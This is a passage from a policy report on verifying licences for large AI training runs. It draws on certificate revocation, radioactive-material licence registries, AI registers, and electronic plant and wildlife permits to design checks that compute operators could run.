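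By March 2015, authorities had revoked over 8% of unexpired certificates, compared with just over 1% before Heartbleed. Most of these revocations were precautionary, so the 8% is not an estimate of stolen keys. It probably understates how many certificates needed replacing. Earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues found that a month after Heartbleed was disclosed, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so. Some owners revoked a certificate and then kept using it on some of their equipment.

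Revocation lists were as unwieldy as browser makers had feared. Half were smaller than 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. To check the median certificate, a browser would have had to download a 51-kilobyte list, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 megabytes. Authorities replaced 95% of lists within 24 hours, so browsers would have saved little by keeping copies.

No browser passed all the tests in its default settings. Internet Explorer 11 came closest and was the only one that rejected a website's own certificate when it could not find out whether the certificate had been revoked. Firefox ignored revocation lists and accepted a certificate if its OCSP query failed. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Two Android browsers requested a signed status from websites but accepted the certificate even when that status was "revoked".

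These tests measured whether news of a revocation reached the browser, not how many people encountered a stolen certificate. That number may be small, since an attacker also has to intercept the victim's traffic. But the results do show that revocation failed on phones even when there was no attack.

Liu and colleagues disagreed with Langley and wanted browsers to reject certificates when a revocation check got no answer, partly because complaints from users would push certificate authorities to run better services. They also thought the danger of overloading one server was exaggerated, because revocation lists and OCSP answers are signed files that many servers can store and hand out. Extra servers could prevent overloading, but they would not have helped the hotel guest whose network blocked them all.

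### Attached answers and compressed lists

One fix, called stapling, has the website regularly fetch a signed OCSP answer about its own certificate and send it to visitors along with the certificate. Visitors do not have to wait for a separate check, and the authority does not learn who is visiting. But Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates were used solely on servers that supported stapling. A thief with a stolen certificate can also leave the answer out, or attach an unexpired one from before the revocation.

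A certificate could include a marker, called Must-Staple, that required browsers to check for an attached answer on whether the certificate had been revoked. Few site owners asked for the marker, and Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates with it in May 2025.

Google instead compiles short lists of revoked certificates, called CRLSets, and sends them to Chrome in advance. An attacker who wants to keep a list from a user has to block every update from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one query during an attack. But Google capped the file at 250 kilobytes, and Liu and colleagues found only 41,105 of the 11.5 million revoked certificates in it, less than 0.4%. Google was trying to select the important ones, so the percentage exaggerates the risk somewhat. Yet even for the thousand most popular websites, only 41 of 392 revoked certificates ever appeared in the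 lists.

Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts the full set of about three thousand revocation lists at 300 megabytes, which every browser would have to download repeatedly. Mozilla's system, also called CRLite, compresses the full set so that each browser needs to download only about 300 kilobytes a day.

The compression depends on Certificate Transparency, whose public logs contain nearly all certificates. Mozilla's servers can therefore list both the valid and the revoked ones and correct every mistake in the compressed file before sending it out. The servers first build a filter that flags all revoked certificates but also flags some valid ones by chance. They then run every known certificate through the filter and add a second table that separates the wrongly flagged certificates from the revoked ones.

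Schanck counted over 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones in November 2024. If the filter uses six bits for each revoked certificate, it wrongly flags one valid certificate in 2^6, or 64, which makes about 14 million false alarms. The second table needs one bit for each of the 22 million flagged certificates. The total is

6 × 8 million + 22 million = 70 million bits,

or about 8.8 megabytes. Schanck reduced the file to 6.7 megabytes by handling each authority's certificates separately, since some authorities revoke far more often than others.

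Firefox has used CRLite on desktop computers since version 137 and updates the data every 12 hours. In Schanck's trial, the data covered 93% of the certificates that users encountered. Mozilla calls Firefox the only browser with fast and complete revocation checking, and says that Chrome's lists still contain only about 1% of revocations. Most web users therefore still depend on Google's selection of revocations or on other partial checks, more than a decade after Heartbleed.

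### Expiry in place of revocation

Browsers do reliably check a certificate's end date, which they can read without contacting a server, so the web industry has turned to shorter lifetimes. In April 2025 certificate authorities voted 25 to 0, with five abstentions, to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47, and all four browser makers that voted agreed. The text they adopted, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), states that revocation lists and OCSP do not adequately protect users at the internet's present size, and that authorities do not always revoke certificates by the required deadline.

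Under the schedule Scott Helme lists, the maximum certificate lifetime falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt is moving ahead of this schedule. It plans to cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 a year later, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

Since January 2026 any website has also been able to choose a Let's Encrypt certificate that lasts 160 hours, a little over six days (McPherrin, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, 2026). These certificates contain no address for a revocation list or an OCSP server (Aas, *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025*, 2025). If a thief takes the key, the owner gets a new certificate and waits for the old one to expire. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because owners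 would need software that renews them automatically. In July 2026 the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days.

### When an operator gets no answer

The reasons for accepting a website's certificate when a revocation check gets no answer mostly do not apply to an AI operator. A person opening a web page will not wait ten seconds, but a company about to train for 29 days can wait an hour, which is 0.14% of its schedule. Data centers have several dependable connections and no hotel-style login page to block the check. There are few operators, so the issuer can give each a private line and a telephone number. Privacy is also less of a concern, because the issuer already knows who holds the licence, and learning where the holder uses it would help the issuer do its job.

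An operator that accepted licences when the issuer didn't answer would still catch some cheats because, as with signed software, a customer with a revoked licence normally has no control over the operator's connection to the issuer. But a run of 69 million chip-hours costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a company about to lose that much could afford to pay someone to overload the issuer's server. A government that wanted the run to continue could cut the issuer off from every data center in the country. This policy would therefore fail against the richest and most powerful cheats, whose runs matter most.

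If every operator stopped its licensed runs whenever the issuer failed to respond, anyone who took the issuer offline could halt them all. With 12 runs in progress, the licence holders would lose up to $58 million a day at the price assumed earlier. A rival company or a hostile state might attempt this, and an ordinary equipment failure would do the same damage. After two or three stoppages, the companies would press for an exemption and would probably get it.

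Liu and colleagues' suggestion is more useful for licences than it was for browsers. If the issuer publishes a list of all valid licences, as the Covid case suggested, it can sign and date each edition and let many institutions distribute copies. Operators can check the signature, so they can accept the list from any source. An attacker would have to block every copy, and an outage at the issuer would do no harm until the latest list became too old.

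The rules for starting a run should differ from the rules for continuing one. An operator should not start without a fresh list, because a delay at that point does little harm. During the run, it could check for a new list every hour but continue for up to 24 hours on the last one that included the licence. In that time, staff could telephone the issuer and collect a signed list by another route. If they still had no new list after 24 hours, the operator would have to treat the licence as withdrawn (how to stop a run without wasting the work is a separate problem). An outage of more than a day could therefore stop honest holders' runs, which seems acceptable if the issuer has a second signing office in another city.

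### How much training an old answer allows

A holder can use the time between the revocation and the operator's discovery of it to continue training. The most compute it can get in that time is

FLOP after revocation = FLOP per second × greatest permitted age of the answer in seconds.

The example cluster of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The table gives the worst case, in which the issuer revokes the licence just after a check, or just after the run begins if there are no checks.

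| Rule | Longest training after revocation | FLOP | Share of a 10^26 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every hour | 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 | 0.14% |
| Check every day | 24 hours | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5% |
| Check every week | 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 24% |
| Licence lasting 160 hours, no checks | 160 hours | 2.3 × 10^25 | 23% |
| Licence lasting 47 days, no checks | The whole 29-day run | 10^26 | 100% |

If revocations come at random times, the average for each of the three checking rules is half the figure shown. Daily checks are worth having, since a weekly check would let a company with a revoked licence complete almost a quarter of the run. The web's 47-day limit would give no protection, because the run would end first.

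These figures assume that each check gets a current answer. An operator that checked every day but received a list up to a week old could be eight days behind, long enough to perform 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The issuer must therefore sign new lists at least as often as it wants operators to notice changes. Under the rule of hourly checks and a 24-hour limit, a holder could normally train for at most an hour after its licence was revoked, and someone who blocked every new list could extend that to a day.

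A fixed interval also becomes too long as clusters grow. A million of the same chips would perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a day, over a third of the cap. The licence could instead require a new answer each time the run uses another 1% of its cap, which would be about every seven hours for the example cluster and every 42 minutes for one ten times as large.

Very short licences would also limit the exposure, but an outage would still be a danger because a run must stop if the issuer can't renew its licence. Let's Encrypt suggests renewing a certificate after about two thirds of its life, which for a 160-hour licence would leave 53 hours to deal with a failure. Renewing twelve live licences on that schedule would take two or three signatures a day, and officials who sign that often on an offline machine may stop reading what they sign.

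It would be better to sign each licence once, offline, and keep a separate key for signing the list of current licences on a connected machine. A thief who stole only the list key could keep a withdrawn licence on the list or leave out a valid one, but could not create a new licence.

The exposure figures exclude the time the issuer takes to decide whether to revoke. After Heartbleed that was the longest delay, as most of the affected site owners had not acted after a month. An AI authority that spent a week investigating a holder would allow another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training before revoking the licence. Officials may hesitate because revocation on the web is final, and APNIC warns that an authority must never put a revoked certificate back into use. A daily list of valid licences makes temporary suspension possible. The issuer could leave a licence off the list while it investigated,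 state that the omission was temporary, and restore the licence if the holder had done nothing wrong.

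## Registries of radioactive-material licences and of AI models

An operator can check whether a licence is still valid by asking the issuer to consult its registry, an official database of licences. The United States has had a registry for radioactive-material licences since 2013. Hospitals use these materials to treat cancer and industrial firms use them to find flaws in welds, but terrorists could scatter them with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". Anyone who sells the more dangerous quantities must first check that the buyer has a licence and that it allows the amount ordered. An AI operator would have to make a similar check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the American controls three times with undercover investigators.

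### What a seller has to check

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses these materials in some states, and state regulators license them in the other 39. The NRC sorts quantities into five categories. Category 3 begins at the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times.

The duty to check covers only categories 1 and 2. NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013) requires the seller to confirm before the transfer that the buyer's licence allows the type, form and quantity of material. For category 1, the seller must also confirm the delivery address. The seller can check through NRC's License Verification System or with the authority that issued the licence, and must keep proof of the check for three years.

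The system draws on two databases, one of licences and one that tracks each category 1 or 2 item from manufacture to disposal. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), a seller can use the system to confirm that a buyer's licence is valid and accurate, that it allows the purchase, and that the buyer's current stock is within the licensed limit.

The check on stock is weaker than it sounds. The system warns the seller if the buyer is already over the limit, but NRC officials told GAO that licences were too complex for software to work out how much room a buyer had left. Suppose a buyer has a limit of 100 units, holds 90 and orders 50. Both the stock and the order are below 100, so on GAO's description the seller would get no automatic warning, although the purchase would bring the total to 140. The stock figure may also be out of date, because companies have until the end of the next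 business day to report a transfer. An AI issuer could avoid the first problem by writing the cap as a single number of FLOP, which software can easily subtract from. (Keeping the figure for compute already used up to date across several operators is harder.)

Two other parts of the NRC rule would be unsafe to copy. If the system is down and the seller can't reach the issuer, the seller may accept the buyer's own written statement, as long as the seller confirms it by the end of the next business day. Under a similar rule for AI, a customer could train unchecked from Friday evening to Monday evening. In that time, the example cluster of 100,000 chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of its cap. The NRC rule also exempts transfers within one organisation, and copying that exemption would let AI companies with their own data centers train without any check.

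### Three undercover tests

Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, describe the first test, done before NRC had built its verification system. GAO's investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper and applied for one licence from NRC and another from a state regulator. NRC mailed them a genuine licence after about four weeks, without visiting the company. The investigators removed the licence's limit on quantity and sent the altered version to two suppliers. Both offered to sell them machines containing radioactive material, and one offered a discount for a larger order. Together, the machines would have contained a category 3 quantity.

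One supplier's representative told the investigators that his company did not ask NRC about customers' licences. It compared each order with the limit on the licence, but this did not protect against a customer who had changed the limit. The investigators withdrew their state application because the examiner said she would visit their company's office, and they had none.

NRC suspended this part of its licensing programme while it decided what to correct, and from 2008 it told its staff to visit every applicant they did not already know. GAO tested these visits in its 2016 investigation by renting empty premises for three fictitious companies and applying for three licences. It left the premises bare so that a careful official would refuse the licence. Two regulators refused, but the official from the third accepted the company's promises about what it would build and whom it would hire,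 and handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

One seller then agreed to supply material based on the genuine licence, and another agreed based on an altered copy. Each order was for a category 3 quantity, so neither seller had to consult the NRC, but the two orders together added up to a category 2 quantity.

The regulator that granted this licence had received satisfactory ratings in its latest NRC review. One of the two that refused had recently been under heightened oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. Routine audits could similarly mislead an international body that certified AI issuers, so it should also send the issuers false applications to see whether they notice.

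In the test described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged a licence rather than apply for one, and used the forgery to order category 3 quantities of radioactive material from two American sellers. Both shipped the material, which the investigators refused on delivery and sent straight back. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that GAO had set up five shell companies, and that an attempt to order from a third seller failed because somebody recognised the licence as fraudulent. The third seller seems to be the foreign one that, according to GAO, asked a state regulator about the licence. The regulator contacted the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and GAO abandoned the purchase. No American rule required the seller to ask, and it risked losing the sale by doing so.

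Across the three tests, five American sellers accepted an altered or forged licence, and the only seller known to have caught one was abroad. Six cases are too few to estimate how often sellers check. But any of the five could have discovered the fraud by calling the regulator, much as licensing officers in the arms trade could have exposed cheap end-use certificates. GAO concluded that paper licences were too easy to alter. It recommended that NRC add security features to the licences and immediately require sellers to verify category 3 licences with the regulator.

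The tests give no direct evidence on how well the License Verification System works. GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities in 2022 because sellers would have had to verify the licence. The tests did show that sellers often skip the check when it is optional. That is a good reason to require operators to check every AI licence, including those of long-standing customers.

### Why category 3 is still exempt

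The NRC's staff have twice failed to persuade the commissioners to tighten controls on category 3 material. In 2009 they recommended adding it to the tracking database, and the commissioners split two to two. In *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*, Dorman (2022) submitted a draft rule that would have required sellers to verify a category 3 licence within the seven days before a transfer. He estimated the net cost at about $23.1 million.

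In *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability Rulemaking*, Commissioner Crowell voted for the draft and cited GAO's findings. But the commissioners tied again in March 2024, and a Federal Register notice (2024) ended the rulemaking the following month.

GAO and NRC disagree about which harms to count. NRC considers prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, and it told GAO that a dirty bomb made with category 3 material would not do enough damage to justify an emergency order. GAO also counts evacuation and cleanup. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million, nearly seven times Dorman's estimate for the rule. The rule would not have prevented the accident, which did not involve a false licence, but the accident suggests that NRC leaves out most of the cost of a release.

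NRC had stopped work on the change, so GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) asked Congress to consider ordering it. As of March 2026, GAO had recorded no further action. In April 2026, NRC proposed revising its security rules for categories 1 and 2 (*Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2*, Federal Register, 2026), and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 for the final version. If an AI law left it to a regulator to add the duty to check, that step could stall in the same way, so legislators should write the duty into the law itself.

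Sellers often can't look up a category 3 licence in the system. In 2024 only 13 of the 39 states with their own regulators kept such licences in NRC's database, up from 4 of 37 in 2016. A seller who finds no record therefore can't tell whether the licence is false or comes from a state that doesn't upload them. AI issuers can remove this doubt by agreeing that a licence takes effect only when it appears in the registry. An operator could then refuse any licence that wasn't there.

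NRC also plans to test QR codes on its licences, which could link a paper licence to an official record. It postponed this work so that it could modernise the verification system first. According to GAO, as of March 2026 NRC expected to finish between January and March 2027, almost 20 years after the first undercover test.

### AI registers in China, the European Union and New York

Governments have also begun to register AI. The registers in China, the EU and New York cover services, systems and developers, but none records permission for a training run.

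China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has published a list of approved generative AI services since April 2024. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The list gives each service's name, company, province, filing number and filing date. It had 302 entries by the end of 2024 and has grown since. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so anyone can check an app against the list. If an app copied another company's number, the company names would not match.

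A cloud company could use China's list to check that a customer has permission to offer a chatbot to the public, but not to check a training run, because the list has no compute cap, site or end date, and a service normally gets its number after the model has been trained. The list shows that a government can publish the names of licensed AI companies without obvious harm to them, though publishing a name before training would be more sensitive because it would reveal the company's plan to train a model.

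The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a database of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The duty to register had not yet taken effect in December 2026. Most entries will be public and include the provider, the system's purpose and whether it is still on the market. If an outside body has certified the system, the entry will also include the certificate's number and expiry date. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a restricted part that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

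A training licence would need several of these fields. But the provider enters the data, and most high-risk systems need no outside certificate because the provider assesses them itself. An entry is therefore usually a company's statement about its own product, and does not show an operator that any authority has approved it. The Act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but does not need the Commission's consent to start training. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

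New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, registers developers. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the office confirmed filings to operators, an operator could learn that a customer was a registered developer and perhaps who its main owners were. That would help the operator check whether the customer is the licence holder, but the filing grants no permission and sets no limit on compute. A company could also be lawfully absent from the register, for instance if it is new and has plenty of investment but little revenue.

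### Public and permissioned registries

A registry of training licences would have to be built for the purpose, and its designers would have to decide whether to make it public or permissioned, meaning that only approved parties, such as operators and regulators, could read it.

| | Public registry | Permissioned registry |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Anyone can compare a licence with the official entry | Only approved readers can, so a false entry may last longer |
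| Commercial secrecy | Rivals learn who plans to train and at what size | Rivals learn this only from a leak or as approved readers |
| National security | Foreign governments can read about sensitive runs and sites | The issuer can restrict those entries |
| Outages | Anyone can keep a copy | Readers need the issuer's server unless it sends them copies |
| Record of queries | None, if readers download the whole list | The issuer can see who looked up which licence, and when |

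The best argument for a public registry is that nobody has to trust the issuer to decide who can read it. An issuer that controls access could refuse it to operators in a country with which it has a dispute, and those operators would then have to turn away holders of valid licences or serve them unchecked. With a public registry, a new data-center company can check licences on its first day. Outsiders can also question a suspicious entry, and if the registry is an append-only log, the issuer cannot quietly remove it.

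A permissioned registry can hold much more information than a public one. To decide whether a licence covers a run, an operator needs the exact cap, the sites, the conditions and preferably the compute already used, and few companies would agree to publish all of that. A registry that logged every query would also keep proof of each check, which sellers of radioactive material have to keep themselves. The issuer would also notice if three operators looked up the same licence in one week, which might mean that the holder was planning to use its cap three times.

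The same record would be valuable to a spy, because it would show which AI company was negotiating with which operator. A registry open to all operators would also show competitors each other's training plans, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon both rent out compute and develop their own models. The issuer should therefore let an operator open an entry only with a code that the customer supplies, so that each operator sees only the licences its own customers present.

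National security is the hardest objection to a public registry. Governments will want to hide military training runs, and the EU has agreed to hide police and border systems. A restricted section modelled on the EU's would not work for licences because no operator could read it, and at least the operator hosting the run would need access. Some of that operator's staff might need security clearance.

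A permissioned registry with a few dozen operators can send each of them a signed copy every day to use if the server fails, so outages matter less to this choice. Every operator would then have a file of all the licences, so the issuer should encrypt each entry with the code the customer holds.

A permissioned registry is better for the operator's own check, mainly because it can hold more detail. But it is worse at exposing a careless or corrupt issuer, because the people most likely to object can't see which licences the issuer has granted.

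### Publishing only the serial number, issuer and status

A middle design would publish only the serial number, issuer and status of each licence, for example "2027-0041, national AI authority, valid". Entries would omit the holder's name and the size and location of the training run. The operator would get the full licence from the customer, check its signature and look up its serial number in the public list. Anyone could copy the list, and operators that downloaded all of it would leave no record of which customer they were checking.

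A serial number alone, though, would not have stopped the alterations in GAO's first two tests. The investigators had changed genuine licences, so a search for the number would presumably have found a valid entry. A digital signature would expose such a change unless a thief had the issuer's key. The thief could then sign a second licence with the number 2027-0041 and a cap ten times as high, and the list would still show that number as valid. The issuer can prevent this by adding a fourth fact to the list, the hash of the licence, which the second licence would not match. As with the log of hashes, each licence would need to contain a long random number.

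The list would also let readers infer things it doesn't state. If only one company in a country could afford a run above the licensing threshold, a new serial number from that country's issuer would identify the holder. If the status then changed from "valid" to "suspended", investors and rivals would learn that the company was in trouble before the issuer had finished its inquiry. Holders would be harder to identify if the issuer were international or served several countries, because more companies could hold any given licence.

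The status field needs the value "completed" as well as "valid", "withdrawn" and "suspended". Without it, a holder could finish the licensed run early and use the remaining weeks of the licence to start another. The issuer would depend on the operator to report that the run had ended.

Such a list, like a log of hashes, would not let outsiders notice that an issuer had licensed a company with no staff, as one regulator did in GAO's 2016 test. Publishing each licence's holder, cap and dates as well would be better, if governments will accept it. If they won't, the short list with hashes would still let operators reject forged and withdrawn licences, as long as someone who stole a signing key could not also change the list. The international body would then need full access to the records behind the list, because no other outsider could judge whether a licence should have been granted.

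## Electronic permits for trade in wildlife and plants

A registry helps only if the operator looks up the licence. The issuer could instead send each licence straight to the operator. Over 100 countries already exchange plant health certificates this way. The countries in the main wildlife trade treaty first discussed electronic permits in 2004, but most of them still issue paper ones for traders to carry.

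### How a plant certificate crosses a border

Imported plants can carry pests, so the importing country usually requires a phytosanitary certificate. The exporting country's plant protection authority issues it to confirm that the shipment meets the importing country's plant health rules. An ePhyto is this certificate in the form of a data file. The secretariat of the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty on plant pests, runs the system for exchanging these files.

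IPPC (2018) describes how a country issues and sends a certificate. The exporting company enters the details of its shipment and applies for a certificate. An inspector checks the application, and an officer issues the certificate or rejects the request. Software then sends the certificate to a central server called the Hub, which passes it to the importing country's authority. The exporter has no chance to change the version that the authority receives.

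The Hub passes certificates from one country's authority to another's. According to IPPC's *Security of ePhytos* (2016), a design document, it reads only the details it needs for delivery, such as the two authorities and the type and number of the certificate. After delivery it deletes the certificate and keeps a record of the transaction. Each authority proves its identity to the Hub with a digital certificate. Encryption protects the file on its way to and from the Hub, but not while it is on the Hub, unless the two countries have arranged that themselves. Without such an arrangement, someone who broke into the Hub could read certificates awaiting delivery.

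A country with its own certification software registers for the Hub and connects to it. A country without such software can use the Generic ePhyto National System (GeNS), a web-based program that is automatically connected to the Hub, according to IPPC's *The Global ePhyto Hub* (2019). GeNS can also print paper certificates for destinations that don't use the Hub.

By May 2026, 151 countries had registered and over 100 were exchanging certificates, according to IPPC's *Strengthening global digital phytosanitary certification* (2026). It reports over 250,000 certificates a month, or about one every ten seconds, while IPPC (2026) gave an average of 300,000 in March.

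The project was cheap, at about $1.7 million according to STDF's *ePhyto Solution Evaluation Report*, which was commissioned by the trade development fund that paid for most of the project. With the Hub, countries also did not have to negotiate a separate arrangement with each trading partner, which could have required 4,950 arrangements for 100 countries. The Philippines and Australia had such an arrangement from 2019. It put the import clearance number on the certificate so that officials could check one document against the other. PortCalls' *PH improves ePhyto exchange with Australia and Thailand* reports that the Philippines has since moved to the Hub.

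Relying on one server also carries risks. In early January 2026, the ePhyto system's security certificate expired because a scheduled freeze on software changes had kept technicians from renewing it in time. Some GeNS users had no access for about 33 hours. IPPC's *Examen des incidents récents dans le cadre d'ePhyto* (2026) adds that a few countries had problems for several weeks because their national systems needed separate repairs. The service's operator must now override a freeze when necessary to prevent an outage. IPPC (2025) reports that contributions from several governments cover a minimum service until the end of 2027, but not improvements or unexpected events.

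### Why wildlife permits are still mostly on paper

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) requires permits for trade in the animals and plants it lists. Each country has a Management Authority, which issues the permits, and a Scientific Authority, which advises on whether the trade is sustainable. Officials protect paper permits with security paper and stamps, and can compare a doubtful signature with sample signatures that the issuing authority has registered.

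CITES permits also have a safeguard, called endorsement, that most of the documents described so far lack. When the goods leave, a border officer writes the quantity actually exported on the permit and signs it. Without endorsement, a trader with a permit for 100 skins could export 60 and add 40 smuggled skins on the way, and officers in the importing country would see a quantity that matched the permit.

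Countries have been slow to adopt electronic permits. In a 2023 survey, 33 of 163 countries had partly introduced an electronic system and 14 were planning one, according to CITES's *Electronic systems and information technology* (2025). None reported a full system, which would include exchanging permits with other countries. By comparison, the United Nations' *Digital and Sustainable Trade Facilitation* (2025) found that 70% of 174 countries had at least begun moving plant and food health certificates to electronic systems, though only 32% had finished.

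CITES's earlier decision *Electronic permitting* called for work on a clearing-house, or central exchange, for electronic permits. The decision that members adopted in December 2025, *Electronic systems and information technology*, still only invites them to use electronic systems and try alternatives to endorsement on paper.

The CITES Secretariat attributes part of the delay to a lack of money in developing countries. The order in which the two treaties built their systems probably matters too. The IPPC offered countries a working exchange and free-standing software together, so a new member could start exchanging certificates with others at once. CITES also has ready-made software, but by early 2025 only Mozambique and Sri Lanka had installed it, and they had no working exchange to join.

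Endorsement makes the task harder still. An ePhyto is complete when the plant authority issues it, but a CITES permit also needs an entry from a border officer. That officer usually works for a different agency and may have no internet connection. The Secretariat studied QR codes as a substitute and recommended a code containing encrypted data with a digital signature, which an officer can check offline. It rated the security of a code that only links to the permit online as poor. Some countries worry that border officers won't recognise all the different substitutes.

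### The great apes from Guinea

In late 2010, the CITES Secretariat learned of increasingly regular exports of chimpanzees from Guinea on permits that described them as captive-bred. Such permits are one of the easiest ways to move a great ape between countries, according to allAfrica. A Secretariat team visited Guinea in September 2011 and found that the country had never had commercial breeding of any species covered by the treaty.

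*The CITES Secretariat and the epitome of double standards*, a 2016 article criticising the Secretariat, counts at least 104 chimpanzees and 10 gorillas officially reported as exported to China between 2007 and 2011. allAfrica estimates about 150 apes, including bonobos.

China told the CITES Secretariat that it had approved each import only after Guinea's Management Authority confirmed in writing that the export permit was valid. CITES's *Great apes exported from Guinea to China from 2009 to 2011* (2014) reports this as China's own account. If this is accurate, Chinese officials made the check that licensing officers in the arms trade often failed to make, but it did not help because the office that confirmed the permits was the source of the fraud. They would have learned more by asking which facility had bred the animals.

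The fraud did not show up in Guinea's files either. The Secretariat's team asked for every permit issued since 2009 and received copies of 126, none for chimpanzees or gorillas. Either the office withheld some copies or someone there had issued permits without recording them. In August 2015, police arrested Ansoumane Doumbouya, a former head of the authority, while he was carrying blank official export permits, according to Fox News' *Guinea arrests ex-wildlife director for alleged trafficking of chimps, endangered wildlife*. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for selling fraudulent permits, and Guinea's president later pardoned him.

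Trade was generally suspended about two and a half years after the first suspicions. The Secretariat needed Guinea's consent to visit, which Guinea gave only after the Secretariat had raised the matter with the treaty's Standing Committee in August 2011. The Secretariat warned all members that September, and China stopped imports from Guinea immediately. Guinea received a formal warning a year later and failed to send the report the committee had requested. The committee then voted unanimously for a suspension, which the Secretariat announced in May 2013. The example cluster could complete about thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP in two and a half years, so an AI body would need the power to suspend an issuer during an investigation.

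The suspension covered all commercial trade in listed species, not just apes. More than ten years later, in CITES's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2023), the Secretariat still advised keeping the suspension because Guinea had made very little progress. In February 2025, however, the committee declined to suspend exports of long-tailed macaques from Cambodia despite doubts about whether the animals were captive-bred, according to Mongabay's *CITES rejects proposed suspension of Cambodian monkey exports* (2025).

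In one exception to Guinea's suspension, the committee allowed it to export an old stock of rosewood on condition that it send a copy of each certificate directly to the Chinese authority and the Secretariat before the containers left. The Secretariat added up the volumes and found that Guinea had issued certificates for 13,991 cubic metres, although its inventory had recorded only 12,882. Guinea replied that the inventory was too low. The copies did not show which figure was right, but they revealed the extra 1,109 cubic metres while China could still refuse them. China agreed to follow the Secretariat's instructions on how much to accept.

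### Sending a licence straight to the operator

In a similar arrangement for AI, the company would first tell the issuer which operator it had chosen. The issuer would then send that operator the signed licence, encrypted so that only the operator could read it. The licence could include the operator's booking number to tie it to one order for chips, much as the Philippine–Australian certificates included the import clearance number. The operator would then check the signature and the customer's key as usual.

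The operator would report the start of the run, the compute used each day and the final total. This would serve the same purpose as the CITES endorsement. If a company used 6 × 10^25 FLOP of a 10^26 cap, the issuer would mark the licence as completed, and the remaining 4 × 10^25 would lapse. Singapore already does something similar for wildlife, with software that checks a trader's recorded stock before passing on an application to re-export.

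Direct transmission would also be safer than a digital signature alone, because someone who stole the issuer's signing key would still need access to its delivery channel. Since the issuer would know which operator had each licence, it could also tell that operator about a withdrawal at once, by telephone if necessary.

It would not stop a corrupt issuer, since Guinea's own authority had given China written confirmation. Operators should therefore also send each report to an international body. If the issuer handed over an incomplete file, as Guinea's authority apparently did, the body could find the missing licence by comparing the file with the operators' reports. When the data center is in another country, that country's government may also want to approve the run. It should examine the safety evidence itself, because its approval would add little if it relied on the first government's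 word, as China did.

### Carried by the customer or sent by the issuer

Alternatively, the customer can hold the signed licence and upload it to whichever operator it chooses. The methods differ mainly in who must be available and when.

| | Customer carries the licence | Issuer sends it through a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the run | None for delivery | Usually short, but an outage can hold up delivery |
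| Change of operator | Customer uploads the same file again | Issuer must send it to the new operator |
| Withdrawal | Operator must look up the status | Issuer can notify the operator |
| Record of use | None unless the operator files one | Operator reports through the same channel |
| Issuer's country leaves | Operator can still check the signature, but not the current status | Delivery and status messages stop |

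Delay matters little here because a company can name its operator a week in advance. Carrying the licence is more useful if an operator's data center fails and the company has to move quickly to another. The issuer should still approve the move, because the licence names the sites.

A hub for AI licences would reduce the number of connections needed. Ten issuers and 40 operators would need 400 direct links, but only 50 through a hub, all using the same format. Traffic alone would not require a hub, because an issuer that grants one licence a week could deliver each by hand. However, a hub would give spies a single target, so encryption from issuer to operator should be compulsory, though it is optional for plant certificates.

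An outage like the one in January 2026 would delay the start of a 29-day run by less than 5% of the run's length. It would do more harm if notices of withdrawal also had to pass through the hub, because a run could continue after its licence was withdrawn. The example cluster performs about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 33 hours, nearly 5% of its cap, and almost half its cap in two weeks. If the hub also distributed the list of valid licences, and each list expired after 24 hours, the outage would halt every run that relied on the list. The hub should therefore carry only licences and reports of use.

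A state might leave the hub over a political dispute or because it no longer wants to pay. A country that left the ePhyto Hub could go back to paper certificates, and border officers could still inspect the plants. An AI authority that left could give its signed licences to the companies to carry, but operators could not reliably learn of withdrawals unless the authority kept publishing its list elsewhere. The authority might also stop acting on operators' reports.

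The members should agree in advance that if an authority leaves, operators will start no new runs on its licences until it has arranged another way to publish their status and receive reports. For runs already under way, the international body could do both if it already had copies of the licences. An authority that used shared software like GeNS would also need a copy of its own records before it lost access.

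## Counting compute against one licence at several cloud providers

Suppose a company holds a valid licence for up to 10^26 FLOP. It shows the licence to three operators and books a run of 10^26 FLOP with each. Every operator confirms that the licence is genuine and current, that the customer controls the holder's key, and that the run fits within the cap. Each operator is right about its own run, but together they supply 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the cap.

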